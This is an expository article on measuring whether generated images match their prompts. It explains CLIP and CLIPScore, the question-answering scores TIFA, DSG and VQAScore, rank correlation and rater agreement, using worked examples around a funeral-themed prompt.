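# Measuring whether generated images match the meaning of their text

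## What it means for a generated image to match its text

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures paired with text. Most models use diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains, using a numerical representation of the prompt to guide each step. Others build the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text and the earlier pieces (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *T2I-ReasonBench*). Neither method guarantees that the picture shows what the text describes. A model may leave out an object, put the red coat on the wrong person or draw five apples instead of three. Because the noise differs from run to run, the same prompt can produce a good picture and then a bad one.

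Researchers call the degree to which a generated image matches its text text-image alignment. A score, or metric, is a number that a program computes to estimate it. *Evaluating Text to Image Synthesis* (Hartwig, Engel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes alignment from image quality, since a photorealistic picture that ignores the prompt has high quality but low alignment. The paper defines alignment as complete only when the picture shows every detail in the prompt. This definition is a workable start, but it assumes that the prompt is what the picture should match.

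### Words, scene and intent

A score can measure how well a picture matches the words of the prompt, the scene those words describe, or what the writer wanted. According to Sun and colleagues, most benchmarks test the match with the words. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* describes a typical procedure, in which a judge model grades the picture using a checklist of counts, main and secondary subjects, positions, colours, style and contradictions. The judge is a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Its 2026 instructions allow the picture to contain elements that the prompt doesn't mention.

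A prompt usually implies more than it states. If it describes a chocolate bar left on a car's dashboard on a very hot day, readers imagine a melted bar even though the prompt doesn't mention melting. *Beyond Words and Pixels* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests this sort of knowledge with 1,100 prompts. One describes a wet umbrella standing open on a polished floor, so the image should include a puddle. To grade an image, a language model first lists what must be visible if the scene is right. For a lit candle beside a plate of ice cubes, the list includes rounded edges on the ice and water around it. A vision-language model then answers questions about each item from the picture alone. Following the explicit instructions makes up a quarter of the total score, physical and logical correctness half, and finer detail the remaining quarter. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) uses a benchmark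 with fewer steps, in which a judge model checks the picture against a description of the expected scene that the image model does not receive. In both cases a person or model has to describe the implied scene before grading starts, and any mistake or omission in that description affects the score.

Intent, or what the writer wanted the picture to show or convey, is harder to determine. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiker who types "an app icon for hiking". Mountains, boots, a backpack and a trail all fit the words, but she wants the mountains. The paper's system finds this out by letting her choose among labelled pictures. In a study with 128 people, half used the system and half rewrote their prompts by hand. On a questionnaire that added up four ratings of up to seven points each, the system's users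 reported an average alignment of 21.84, against 18.23 for the others, a difference of 19.8%. The questionnaire also covered how well the system helped people express themselves, so the difference does not measure the pictures alone. One participant's request for a bedroom grew from 21 words to 160 and added pastel murals and pop art.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a request may leave a detail open. The writer may be happy with any reasonable choice, may have a definite answer in mind but not have stated it, or may form a preference only by accepting some alternatives and rejecting others. Comparing a picture with the writer's intent makes good sense when the writer had an answer in mind but left it unsaid. When the preference forms only after pictures appear, there is no earlier intent about that detail to compare them with.

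Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by writing the intent themselves. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a language model plays the user and answers questions from a complete description of the intended image. This makes the target fixed and the results repeatable, but it doesn't account for users who change their minds.

### Literal content, connotation and narrative meaning

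In *Rhetoric of the Image*, the French critic Roland Barthes (1977) uses a magazine advertisement for Panzani pasta to separate the layers of a picture's meaning. The photograph shows packets of pasta, a tin, a sachet, tomatoes, onions, peppers and a mushroom coming out of a half-open string bag, in yellows and greens on a red background. A viewer can recognize these things with ordinary perception and a basic knowledge of what the objects are. Barthes calls this layer the literal, or denoted, message.

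The same objects carry connotations. The open bag suggests a return from the market, and with it freshness and home cooking. The tomato, the pepper and the three colours suggest Italy, or "Italianicity" in Barthes's coinage, and the arrangement recalls still-life paintings. These meanings depend on the viewer's background. Barthes remarks that the Italian connotation is a French reading of the picture, one that an Italian would barely notice.

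The literal content (denotation) of a prompt or picture consists of its objects, attributes, counts and relations, and its connotation consists of the feelings, associations and symbolic meanings added to that content. Narrative meaning is a separate category that covers events, their order, their causes and the people in them. A single picture shows one moment, so the viewer has to infer the rest from visual clues. In *A Semiotic Methodology for Assessing the Compositional Effectiveness of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, D'Armenio, Deliège and Dondero (2025) use test prompts that keep the object and verb the same but change the moment: an object is about to fall, is falling, or has fallen. They also criticize existing human ratings and automatic scores for combining position, action and photorealism in one verdict, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong in a bad picture.

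The literal content of the prompt "an empty chair at a table set for two, the evening after the funeral" is a few atoms, or elements that can be checked one at a time: a table, a chair at the table, nobody in the chair, two place settings, evening. Its connotation is absence and grief. Its narrative meaning is that someone has died, the funeral is over, and somebody in the house has laid two places anyway, perhaps from habit. The funeral is hard to put on a checklist because it has already happened and the picture can only hint at it. The prompt also leaves much open, in all the ways that Ram and colleagues describe. The writer may not care about the tablecloth, may know exactly whose chair it is, and may not have decided whether anyone should sit across from it.

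Another image might show a bright dining room at dusk, with a table set for two and balloons hanging from the lamp. A woman laughs towards the kitchen, where her husband has gone to fetch the cake, leaving his chair empty. The image contains the table, the chair, the two settings and the evening, but nothing in it suggests that anyone has died. Under the checklist described above, a judge model could accept the balloons and the laughing woman as extras, unless it counted them as contradicting the funeral. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) goes further and tells the judge model not to reward mood, except where mood directly affects whether the picture visibly satisfies the prompt. The rule is sensible because without it an atmospheric picture could score higher than an accurate one, but most of this prompt's meaning lies in its mood.

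Barthes also observes that a picture by itself has many possible meanings and that a caption narrows them, an effect he calls anchorage. His example is an advertisement for preserves that shows a few fruits scattered around a ladder. The fruits might suggest a poor harvest, but the caption says they could have come from the reader's own garden, which makes the scene seem homely. People who rate generated pictures normally see the prompt next to the picture, and it can act as a caption. A rater who has just read the word "funeral" may see grief in a plain photograph of a chair.

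### How researchers test a score

Researchers test a score by having people rate how well each picture in a set matches its prompt, then comparing the score with those ratings. Hartwig and colleagues treat human judgement as the gold standard for these tests. Sun and colleagues ran a test of typical size. They took 20 prompts from each of four categories and ran them through five image models to make 400 pictures. Three people rated each picture, and the researchers compared the average ratings with their own score and several older ones.

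Ratings and scores run on different scales, so researchers mostly compare orderings. Rank correlation expresses the agreement between two orderings of the same items as a number from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose that four models each produce a picture for the funeral prompt, with these invented results:

| Picture | Average rating (1–5) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: dim room, two places laid, a black coat over the empty chair | 4.7 | 0.74 |
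| B: plain room at dusk, two places laid, one chair empty | 3.7 | 0.70 |
| C: the cheerful dinner | 2.3 | 0.83 |
| D: a crowded table at noon | 1.0 | 0.40 |

Kendall's τ (tau) works on pairs. Four pictures make six pairs, and a pair is concordant if the picture with the higher rating also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower one. A–B, A–D, B–D and C–D are concordant. A–C and B–C are discordant, because the cheerful dinner has the highest score of all. Subtracting the discordant pairs from the concordant ones and dividing by the number of pairs gives

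τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

Spearman's ρ (rho) compares ranks. The raters' order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the score's order is 2, 3, 1, 4, so the ranks differ by 1, 1, 2 and 0, and the squared differences add up to 6. With n pictures, ρ is 1 minus six times that sum divided by n(n² − 1), which here is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Because the differences are squared, one picture far out of place lowers ρ more than several that are slightly out.

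Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here four out of six, or 67%. Random guessing would get 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when people have sorted the pictures into matches and mismatches. It is the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatch, with ties counting half. If A and B are matches and C and D are not, there are four such comparisons. Both matches score higher than D but lower than C, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level even though the pairwise accuracy is above chance.

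Ties also complicate rank correlations. If people rate 100 pictures on a five-point scale, at least 20 must share the same rating, and *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that experts disagree about how well rank correlations handle many ties. Agreement on the order of only a few models is also weak evidence. *PixVerve* (2026) reports that two new scores ranked four image models in the same order as eight participants' preferences did, but four models have only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match 1 time in 24. A score that ranks models correctly may still often rate the worse of two pictures higher for a given prompt.

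### Disagreement between raters, and errors that an average hides

Human raters also disagree with each other. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which they give the same answer, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Measures such as Fleiss's κ (kappa) and Krippendorff's α (alpha) correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing the result by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Suppose two people give the same yes-or-no answer for 80% of the pictures. If both answers are equally common, chance would produce 50% agreement, and the corrected figure is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If 90% of the answers are "yes", chance would produce 82% agreement, and the corrected figure is slightly below zero.

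Disagreement among raters limits how closely any score can match their judgments. When three raters split two to one over whether a picture conveys grief, any verdict contradicts at least one of them. Averaging over more raters reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If the averages of two separate panels correlate at 0.64 and the raters' errors are independent, even a score that tracked the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with either panel at only about 0.8, the square root of 0.64. The limit is probably lower for connotation than for literal content. *Relevance Feedback in Conceptual Image Retrieval* (Torres and Reis, 2008) applies Barthes's distinction between the two to image search, noting that part of any picture's description is factual and part depends on who interprets it. A correlation of 0.6 might therefore be poor for counting apples but close to the limit for judging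 grief.

A score can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be less reliable than a person. Elangovan and colleagues show this with a text-only task in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across the whole set, Krippendorff's α was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority answer and a language model's. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, and human agreement was therefore 1.00, the model reached only 0.83 and gave a different answer from theirs on about one in nine items. This gap is not visible in the overall figures because they include the items that divided people, on which neither a person nor a model can reach high agreement.

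The type of error matters as well. Raters' errors tend to be random and cancel out over many ratings, whereas a program's errors tend to be systematic, so it scores the same kind of picture wrongly every time. *Guidance Matters* (2026) describes one such case. People tend to like colourful pictures, so scores trained on their preferences are higher for images with bright colours. Turning up the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers generation, also makes colours more saturated, so it can raise the score without improving the match.

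An average over a large test set can hide this kind of error. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs of pictures, 950 from prompts about objects and colours and 50 from prompts like the one about the funeral. A score that orders 90% of the first group correctly but only 10% of the second still has a respectable overall accuracy of 86%.

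## How CLIPScore compares a text with an image

CLIPScore estimates how well a picture matches a text. It uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI published in 2021, to turn the text and the picture each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The two embeddings have the same length, and the score measures how closely they point in the same direction. Many of the score's strengths and faults come from the way OpenAI trained CLIP.

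### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. They first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but the model learned slowly because people write many different things next to a picture. They got better results with an easier task, in which the model receives a batch of pictures and their captions and only has to match each caption to its picture. This task was about four times as efficient as predicting the caption's words as an unordered list.

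CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, and each produces one embedding. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Training raises the cosine of each true pair and lowers the cosines of all the false pairs in the batch. For a caption tᵢ and its picture vᵢ, half of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

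Lᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(tᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(tᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all the pictures in the batch, and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in cosine. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right picture. For example, if a caption has a cosine of 0.30 with its own picture and 0.10 with each of two others (invented figures), the right picture gets a probability of about 0.90 at τ = 0.07, its value at the start of training. The other half of the loss compares each picture with all the captions.

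Each batch in CLIP's training held 32,768 image-caption pairs, and nearly all the wrong captions for an image described something else. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to match a photograph of a horse eating grass with its caption when the other captions are about motorcycles, kitchens and weddings. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "the grass is eating the horse", which almost never happens in a random batch. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this by shuffling the words of captions in two standard collections and having CLIP and similar models match them with their pictures. Most of the models lost little accuracy. The researchers infer that contrastive training does little to make a model learn word order.

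### The formula and its first tests

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the trained model into a score without changing it. With c for the embedding of the text and v for that of the picture, the formula is

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore puts the words "A photo depicts" before every text, which slightly improved agreement with human judgments. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale. The observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4 and were never negative, so the scores fall roughly between 0 and 1.

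Take the prompt from the previous section, "an empty chair at a table set for two, the evening after the funeral". Suppose that its cosine is 0.296 with the faithful picture, the dim room with a black coat over the chair, and 0.332 with the cheerful dinner. Both cosines are invented. The scores are then

faithful picture: 2.5 × 0.296 = 0.74
cheerful dinner: 2.5 × 0.332 = 0.83

and the wrong picture wins. This could happen because most of the prompt names furniture, and the furniture is easier to see in a bright dining room. A real encoder might also rank them the other way round, if the black coat brought the first picture closer to "funeral". Either way, no step in the calculation checks whether balloons suit the evening after a funeral.

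Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to judge captions of photographs. Earlier scores compared a machine-written caption with several that people had written for the same photograph. These reference captions cost money to collect, and a good caption that used different words scored badly. CLIPScore needs only the photograph and the caption. The table compares CLIPScore with SPICE, an older score that used four or five reference captions in these tests. The first three rows give Kendall's τ, in versions that adjust for ties, and the last two give the percentage of pairs in which the better caption scored higher.

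| Dataset | Material | CLIPScore | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | 17,000 expert ratings from 1 to 4 | 0.512 | 0.449 |
| Flickr8K-CF | 145,000 yes-or-no judgements | 0.344 | 0.244 |
| Composite | 12,000 ratings | 0.538 | 0.403 |
| Pascal-50S | 4,000 pairs of captions, 48 judgements each | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| FOIL | 32,000 pairs, one caption with a wrong noun phrase | 87.2% | 86.1% |

The Pascal-50S average combines very different results. When one of two human-written captions was wrong for the photograph, CLIPScore picked the right one 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, it agreed with the majority preference in only 56.5% of cases, little better than guessing. This fits CLIP's training, which taught it to tell matching captions from unrelated ones. To check whether CLIP had just memorized the test pictures, Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on 250 of their own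 photographs that had never been online. The score agreed with the majority of three judges 86% of the time, compared with 93% agreement among the judges.

The paper recommends CLIPScore for literal descriptions and reports where it fails on other kinds of text. News captions often name a person or an occasion that can't be confirmed from the photograph. On these, CLIPScore matched human choices 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, an older score that compares wording with a reference caption. Another test compared plain descriptions with livelier comments written in the voice of a personality, such as "dramatic" or "sympathetic". People found the comment more engaging in 65% of pairs, but CLIPScore was higher for the plain description in 80%. When choosing between two such comments, it did no better than a rule based on length. A prompt about a funeral that has already happened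 is more like these news captions and comments than the captions in the table.

### From captions to generated pictures

The formula works for any text and any picture, so researchers could apply it to image models by keeping the text fixed and comparing pictures. It also needs no reference captions, which made it convenient for new prompts. *What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the commonly used measures of whether a generated picture fits its prompt.

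The original tests support this use only indirectly. They mostly involved choosing the better of two captions for a photograph or rating a single caption, whereas comparing image models requires choosing which of several pictures best suits a prompt. CLIP is worse at choosing pictures than at choosing captions, as the Winoground results below show.

CLIPScore is also somewhat circular when the image model itself uses CLIP. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, takes its text embeddings from CLIP, so whatever CLIP's text encoder loses may be missing from both the picture and the score. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) suspect such a shared bias in their own results, because CLIP matched generated paintings to the requested styles surprisingly often, although the researchers found the styles unconvincing. The evidence from Ross and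 colleagues is less clear. An image model built on CLIP embeddings averaged 31.7 on everyday captions, while real photographs averaged 30.6 (these figures appear to be cosines multiplied by 100). But the model also ranked first on three scores that rely on questions about the picture, so it may have been the best of those tested.

### Word order and binding

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built a test that a model cannot pass by recognizing words alone. Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score on an example if it picks the right caption for both pictures, the image score if it picks the right picture for both captions, and the group score if it does all of this. The percentages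 are:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

The image score is the relevant one for comparing generated pictures, and CLIP does worse than chance on it. This can happen because CLIP often gives the same picture the higher cosine similarity with both captions, and an example counts as failed whenever it does.

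Some of these failures have other causes. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore wrote a larger and simpler test. One part has 28,748 cases that test binding, or attaching each attribute to the right object. For example, the model is given a picture of a crouched cat beside an open door and chooses between the correct caption and one that describes an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP was right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is a poor result, since a person could reject the wrong caption in this example without seeing the picture. Another model, BLIP, reached 88% on the same cases.

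Training explains part of this, and geometry may explain the rest. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) consider a picture of two objects. Its embedding should lie close to the embeddings of both objects and far from everything else, so the best position is roughly their sum. If attributes add up in the same way, a red coat beside a blue chair has the same sum as a blue coat beside a red chair. The paper proves that when embeddings are compared by cosine, a space that represents basic content correctly cannot also meet the paper's conditions for binding, spatial relations or negation. Those conditions are strict and the proof concerns a simplified world, so better training could still reduce the errors without removing them. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also suggests that the fault lies in the comparison between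 text and picture. Kang and colleagues propose replacing the single cosine with a grid of similarities between every piece of the text and every patch of the picture, which a small network converts into a score.

### Numbers and negation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, compared the embeddings of 25 number words with those of "fewer" and "more" in nine versions of CLIP. "Zero" was the closest to both. They also drew pictures with different numbers of circles and found that the pictures' embeddings lay close together. They argue that this happens because few captions give an exact number, and a caption like "circles" pulls pictures of any number of circles towards the same place. Random circles differ greatly from photographs, but a retraining experiment supports the idea that missing data is a cause. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) reserved part of each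 training batch for captions with correct counts, and the resulting model reached about 76% on CountBench, a counting test. Larger numbers remained harder, because people tend to write "many" or "a group of" for more than a few objects.

CLIP's errors with negation are more predictable. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, had models choose among four descriptions of a photograph, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer stated what was there, and 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. For a photograph of a dog, "this image does not include a dog" can score higher than "this image does not include a cat", because the first sentence contains the word "dog" and the "not" has little effect. Adding "with no balloons" to the funeral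 prompt could therefore raise the score of the cheerful dinner.

Larger versions of CLIP did no better on this test, and neither did two newer encoders, SigLIP and AIMV2. One cause is again the training text, where negations are rare. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions contain one. Alhamoud and colleagues retrained CLIP on millions of artificial captions with negations and report a 28% gain on the multiple-choice questions. *Not Just What's There* warns that such retraining can damage what the model had already learned, and *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved.

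### Long prompts and the missing scale

CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about three or four sentences. *FineLIP* (2025) attributes this limit to the way CLIP records word order. CLIP learns a separate embedding for each position and has none for a 78th. The 160-word bedroom request from the study by Wen and colleagues would not fit.

The usable length is shorter still. *Long-CLIP* (2024) gradually lengthened captions and found that text beyond about 20 tokens hardly helped the original CLIP find the right picture. To allow 248 tokens, it kept the first 20 positions and stretched the other 57 to four times their length. But *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) found that the stretched model still depends on the opening words. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of a caption reduced its accuracy at finding pictures by 9.7%. Long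 captions usually begin with a one-sentence summary, so a model can learn to match them from the summary alone. Removing that sentence during training and sampling from the rest made the model much less sensitive to sentence order. The funeral prompt takes up about 20 tokens with the prefix, and "funeral" is its last word.

CLIPScores for different prompts also do not share a scale. Ross and colleagues found that real photographs averaged 30.6 with everyday captions but only 21.5 with captions from Winoground, although people had matched the photographs to the captions in both collections. A score of 25 would therefore be below average in the first collection and above average in the second. Scores also tended to rise with prompt length, significantly so for two of the five image sources.

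The training loss helps explain this. Adding 0.05 to a caption's cosines with every picture in the batch leaves the probabilities in the formula above unchanged, because they depend only on differences. The other half of the loss limits such shifts, because they raise the caption's probability for every picture, but nothing ties a given cosine to a given quality of match. It is therefore safer to compare scores for pictures made from the same prompt, or the average scores of several image models over the same set of prompts.

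Newer encoders have made the most progress on the length limit and the bias towards early words, and retraining has helped with numbers up to ten. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also improved binding and word order by adding captions with rearranged words to the training batches. These improvements affect a published CLIPScore only if the researchers used the improved encoder. The two comparisons with people described next, both from 2025, used OpenAI's original models.

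### Agreement with people on generated pictures

Asperti and colleagues used 953 pictures in the style of historical paintings that 12 image models had produced from 73 prompts. People had rated each picture as good, neutral or bad while viewing it alongside others made from the same prompt. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between each picture and its prompt, put the values for each prompt on a common scale and compared them with the average ratings. Across nine versions of CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.44, while the ratings of different people correlated at about 0.7 on average. The real gap may be wider, because average ratings are easier to predict than one person's.

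Two features of the study's design help explain why CLIP's scores didn't agree more closely with human ratings. Many prompts exceeded 77 tokens, so CLIP received a summary of at most 300 characters. The human raters were also judging style and visible defects, which CLIP embeddings barely capture. Adding people's ratings of defects to the cosine similarity raised the correlation to nearly 0.5. But CLIP also missed errors in literal content. When a prompt asked for two knights fighting on horseback and the picture showed only one, people marked it down but CLIP gave it a high score. The same happened with a picture of a kneeling figure who should have been offering a flower to somebody else. CLIP could still tell which of the prompts a picture came from almost 90% of the time, since recognizing a subject is much easier than ranking several pictures of it.

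Agreement was weaker still in a study of illustrations for people with intellectual disabilities. In *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility*, Souayed, Ebling and Gao (2025) used the image model DALL·E 3 to illustrate 400 simplified sentences, and four accessibility experts rated how well the pictures matched the sentences. Over 976 ratings, the correlation with CLIPScore was 0.13. It rose to 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings, after the researchers adjusted for how strict each expert was. The experts did not agree closely with each other either, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.379 on the pictures that all four rated. Unlike Asperti and colleagues, the researchers pooled different sentences without adjusting for the lack of a common scale, which would have lowered the correlation. Many of the sentences were also hard to draw, such as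 one about wonderful memories and a magical night in Moscow.

These figures come from material that is at least partly literal. For symbolic art, the correlation is close to zero. CLIPScore can also rank a typical but wrong picture above a correct one.

Researchers keep using the score mainly because it takes so little computation. CLIP processes each text and each picture once, and comparing them then takes one dot product. Hessel and colleagues processed about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. By contrast, Souayed and colleagues planned 2,600 expert annotations, at 120 Swiss francs an hour, and received 976. CLIP results are also easy to reproduce if a paper names the encoder, because the same encoder and picture give the same result every time. CLIP also serves as the starting point for scores trained on people's preferences.

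## How TIFA, DSG and VQAScore question an image

Researchers can't tell from a low CLIPScore whether the chair is missing or somebody is sitting in it. In 2023 several research groups instead began checking images by having a vision-language model answer questions about them, a task known as visual question answering (VQA). The idea came from research on text summaries, where a program checks whether the summary and the original text lead to the same answers. Some of the image methods use many small questions about parts of the prompt, and others use a single question about all of it.

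### TIFA

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with question Answering, turns the prompt into questions about the image. The language model GPT-3 receives the prompt with 15 worked examples and lists the prompt's elements, such as objects, actions, colours and numbers. For each element it writes a yes-or-no question and, usually, a multiple-choice question, along with the right answers. From "a photo of three dogs", for instance, it takes the element "three" and writes "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with options from 1 to 4.

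A text-only model then answers the same questions from the prompt, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree. People who checked 1,000 of the surviving questions found only seven unreasonable. Finally, a vision-language model answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the share it gets right:

TIFA = correct answers / number of questions

These invented questions and answers show what the quiz might look like for the prompt "an empty chair at a table set for two, the evening after the funeral". The two pictures are the dim room with a black coat over the chair and the cheerful dinner with balloons.

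| Question | Right answer | Dim room | Cheerful dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a chair? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the chair empty or occupied? | empty | empty | empty |
| Is there a table? | yes | yes | yes |
| How many places are set? | two | two | two |
| What time of day is it? | evening | evening | evening |

Both pictures score 5/5. The quiz has no question about the funeral, but GPT-3 might well write one. One of its worked examples describes motorcyclists outside a Polish gathering spot for women, and the sample quiz includes "is this a Polish gathering spot?", which few pictures could settle. GPT-3 could similarly write "what event took place earlier?", with a funeral, a wedding, a birthday and a graduation as the choices. This question would probably pass the filter, which only tests whether the prompt contains the answer. The vision-language model would then have to guess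 from props. Balloons suggest a birthday, so the cheerful dinner would drop to 5/6, and the black coat might suggest a funeral. A plain room at dusk with two places laid fits the prompt but gives no clue about the event.

To test TIFA, Hu and colleagues collected ratings of 800 pictures, which five image models had made from 160 prompts. Spearman's ρ between TIFA and the average ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. TIFA did well partly because raters had to count missing or wrong elements, and to treat a missing object's attributes as missing too, which is roughly what TIFA does automatically. These rules give no credit for conveying an emotion such as grief. The researchers also left out the prompts that one of their source collections had labelled "abstract".

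The vision-language model also makes mistakes. The best of the five models tested gave the same answer as people on 84.5% of 1,029 questions. Most of the wrong answers came from real faults in the pictures, and less than a quarter came from the model's errors.

### DSG

Small questions can still overlap, and their answers can contradict each other. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" test the same thing twice, while "is there a blue motorcycle?" tests two things at once, so a "no" doesn't show which one failed. A vision-language model may also answer that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, designed DSG to avoid these problems. They drew on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who analysed a sentence's meaning by breaking it into simple propositions.

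A language model first lists the prompt's atoms: things, their attributes, the relations between them, and features of the whole picture, such as style or lighting. It then turns each atom into a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "yes", and finally records which questions depend on which. If the answer to "is there a chair?" is "no", then "is the chair empty?" counts as "no" regardless of the vision-language model's answer. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

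Suppose an image model draws a table laid for two in the evening but forgets the chairs. The answers below are again invented.

| Question | Depends on | Model's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a chair? | – | no | no |
| 2. Is there a table? | – | yes | yes |
| 3. Is the chair empty? | 1 | yes | no |
| 4. Is the chair at the table? | 1, 2 | yes | no |
| 5. Is the table set for two? | 2 | yes | yes |
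| 6. Is it evening? | – | yes | yes |

The picture would score 5/6 (0.83) without the dependencies, and it scores 3/6 (0.5) with them. The dim room and the cheerful dinner both score 6/6.

The funeral causes a different problem in DSG than in TIFA. If the language model lists it as a thing, the question becomes "is there a funeral?", and DSG counts "yes" as the correct answer. But the funeral is over, so a faithful picture doesn't show one and loses a point, while a picture with a coffin beside the dining table gains it. Cho and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which DSG took a prompt about giraffes in "their enclosure" and produced a question about whether the enclosure belongs to the giraffes. They conclude that a valid method should leave out details that nobody can verify by looking, which would rule out any question about the funeral.

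Three experts checked the questions for 30 prompts and judged that 96.5% of DSG's were about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. They found 97.5% of DSG's questions free of duplication, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's. It is less clear whether DSG agrees better with people. With the vision-language model PaLI, DSG had a Spearman's ρ of 0.57 with new human ratings of images from the same 160 prompts, and TIFA had 0.43. With another model, InstructBLIP, TIFA was slightly ahead, at 0.46 to DSG's 0.44. With the model that had given TIFA a correlation of 0.60 in the original test, it reached only 0.35 here. Both tests used the same prompts and image models but different raters, so correlations from different papers are hard to compare.

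The dependencies had almost no effect on the correlation, which was 0.570 without them and 0.571 with them. But they raised the share of single questions on which PaLI's answer matched people's from 65.2% to 73.8%. PaLI matched people on 84% of questions about colour, but on only 21% of those about style and 14% of those about text in the picture. On prompts from real users, PaLI gave the pictures a score of about 90%, while people gave them about 47%. Many of these prompts asked for things like a "highly detailed" city, on which the raters also disagreed with each other.

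### VQAScore

Lin, Pathak and colleagues, in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), did away with the quiz. Their score puts the whole prompt into one question:

Does this figure show "{prompt}"? Please answer yes or no.

VQAScore is the probability that the vision-language model assigns to the answer "Yes". Two images can therefore get different scores even if the model would answer "Yes" to both. For example, an image that scores 0.95 ranks above one that scores 0.60.

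The researchers argue that splitting a prompt into questions loses information. For example, for "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG wrote "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". Both questions would also get a "yes" if the person on the phone were angry and the other one happy. The vision-language model that answers the questions can also make mistakes. On DSG's questions for Winoground, the word-order test by Thrush and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose right answer was "no".

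CLIP-FlanT5 was trained for VQAScore. It lets the image and the question influence how each other is represented, whereas in many vision-language models the image comes first and the question can't affect its representation. With CLIP-FlanT5, VQAScore had a group score of 46.0 on Winoground. When the same model answered the questions for TIFA and DSG, they scored 16.0 and 9.8, both below chance.

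For the funeral prompt, VQAScore's single question covers the whole description, including the funeral, which the picture can't confirm. A model that relies mainly on the furniture might give both the dim room and the cheerful dinner a probability of 0.9. A model that takes the balloons into account might give the dinner 0.3, but it might also mark down the dim room, whose only fault is that it doesn't show there has been a funeral. VQAScore could therefore rank the pictures correctly where TIFA and DSG produce a tie, but the score wouldn't show whether the funeral had affected it.

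To test scores on harder prompts, the same group built GenAI-Bench, which contains 1,600 prompts from professional designers. About half of them require counting, comparison, negation or similar reasoning. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports 38,400 ratings of pictures and videos. Krippendorff's α was 0.72 for the pictures, which is high for this kind of task. The results for pictures were:

| Score | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's τ |
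|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 50.8% | 0.118 |
| DSG | 54.6% | 0.224 |
| VQAScore | 64.1% | 0.398 |

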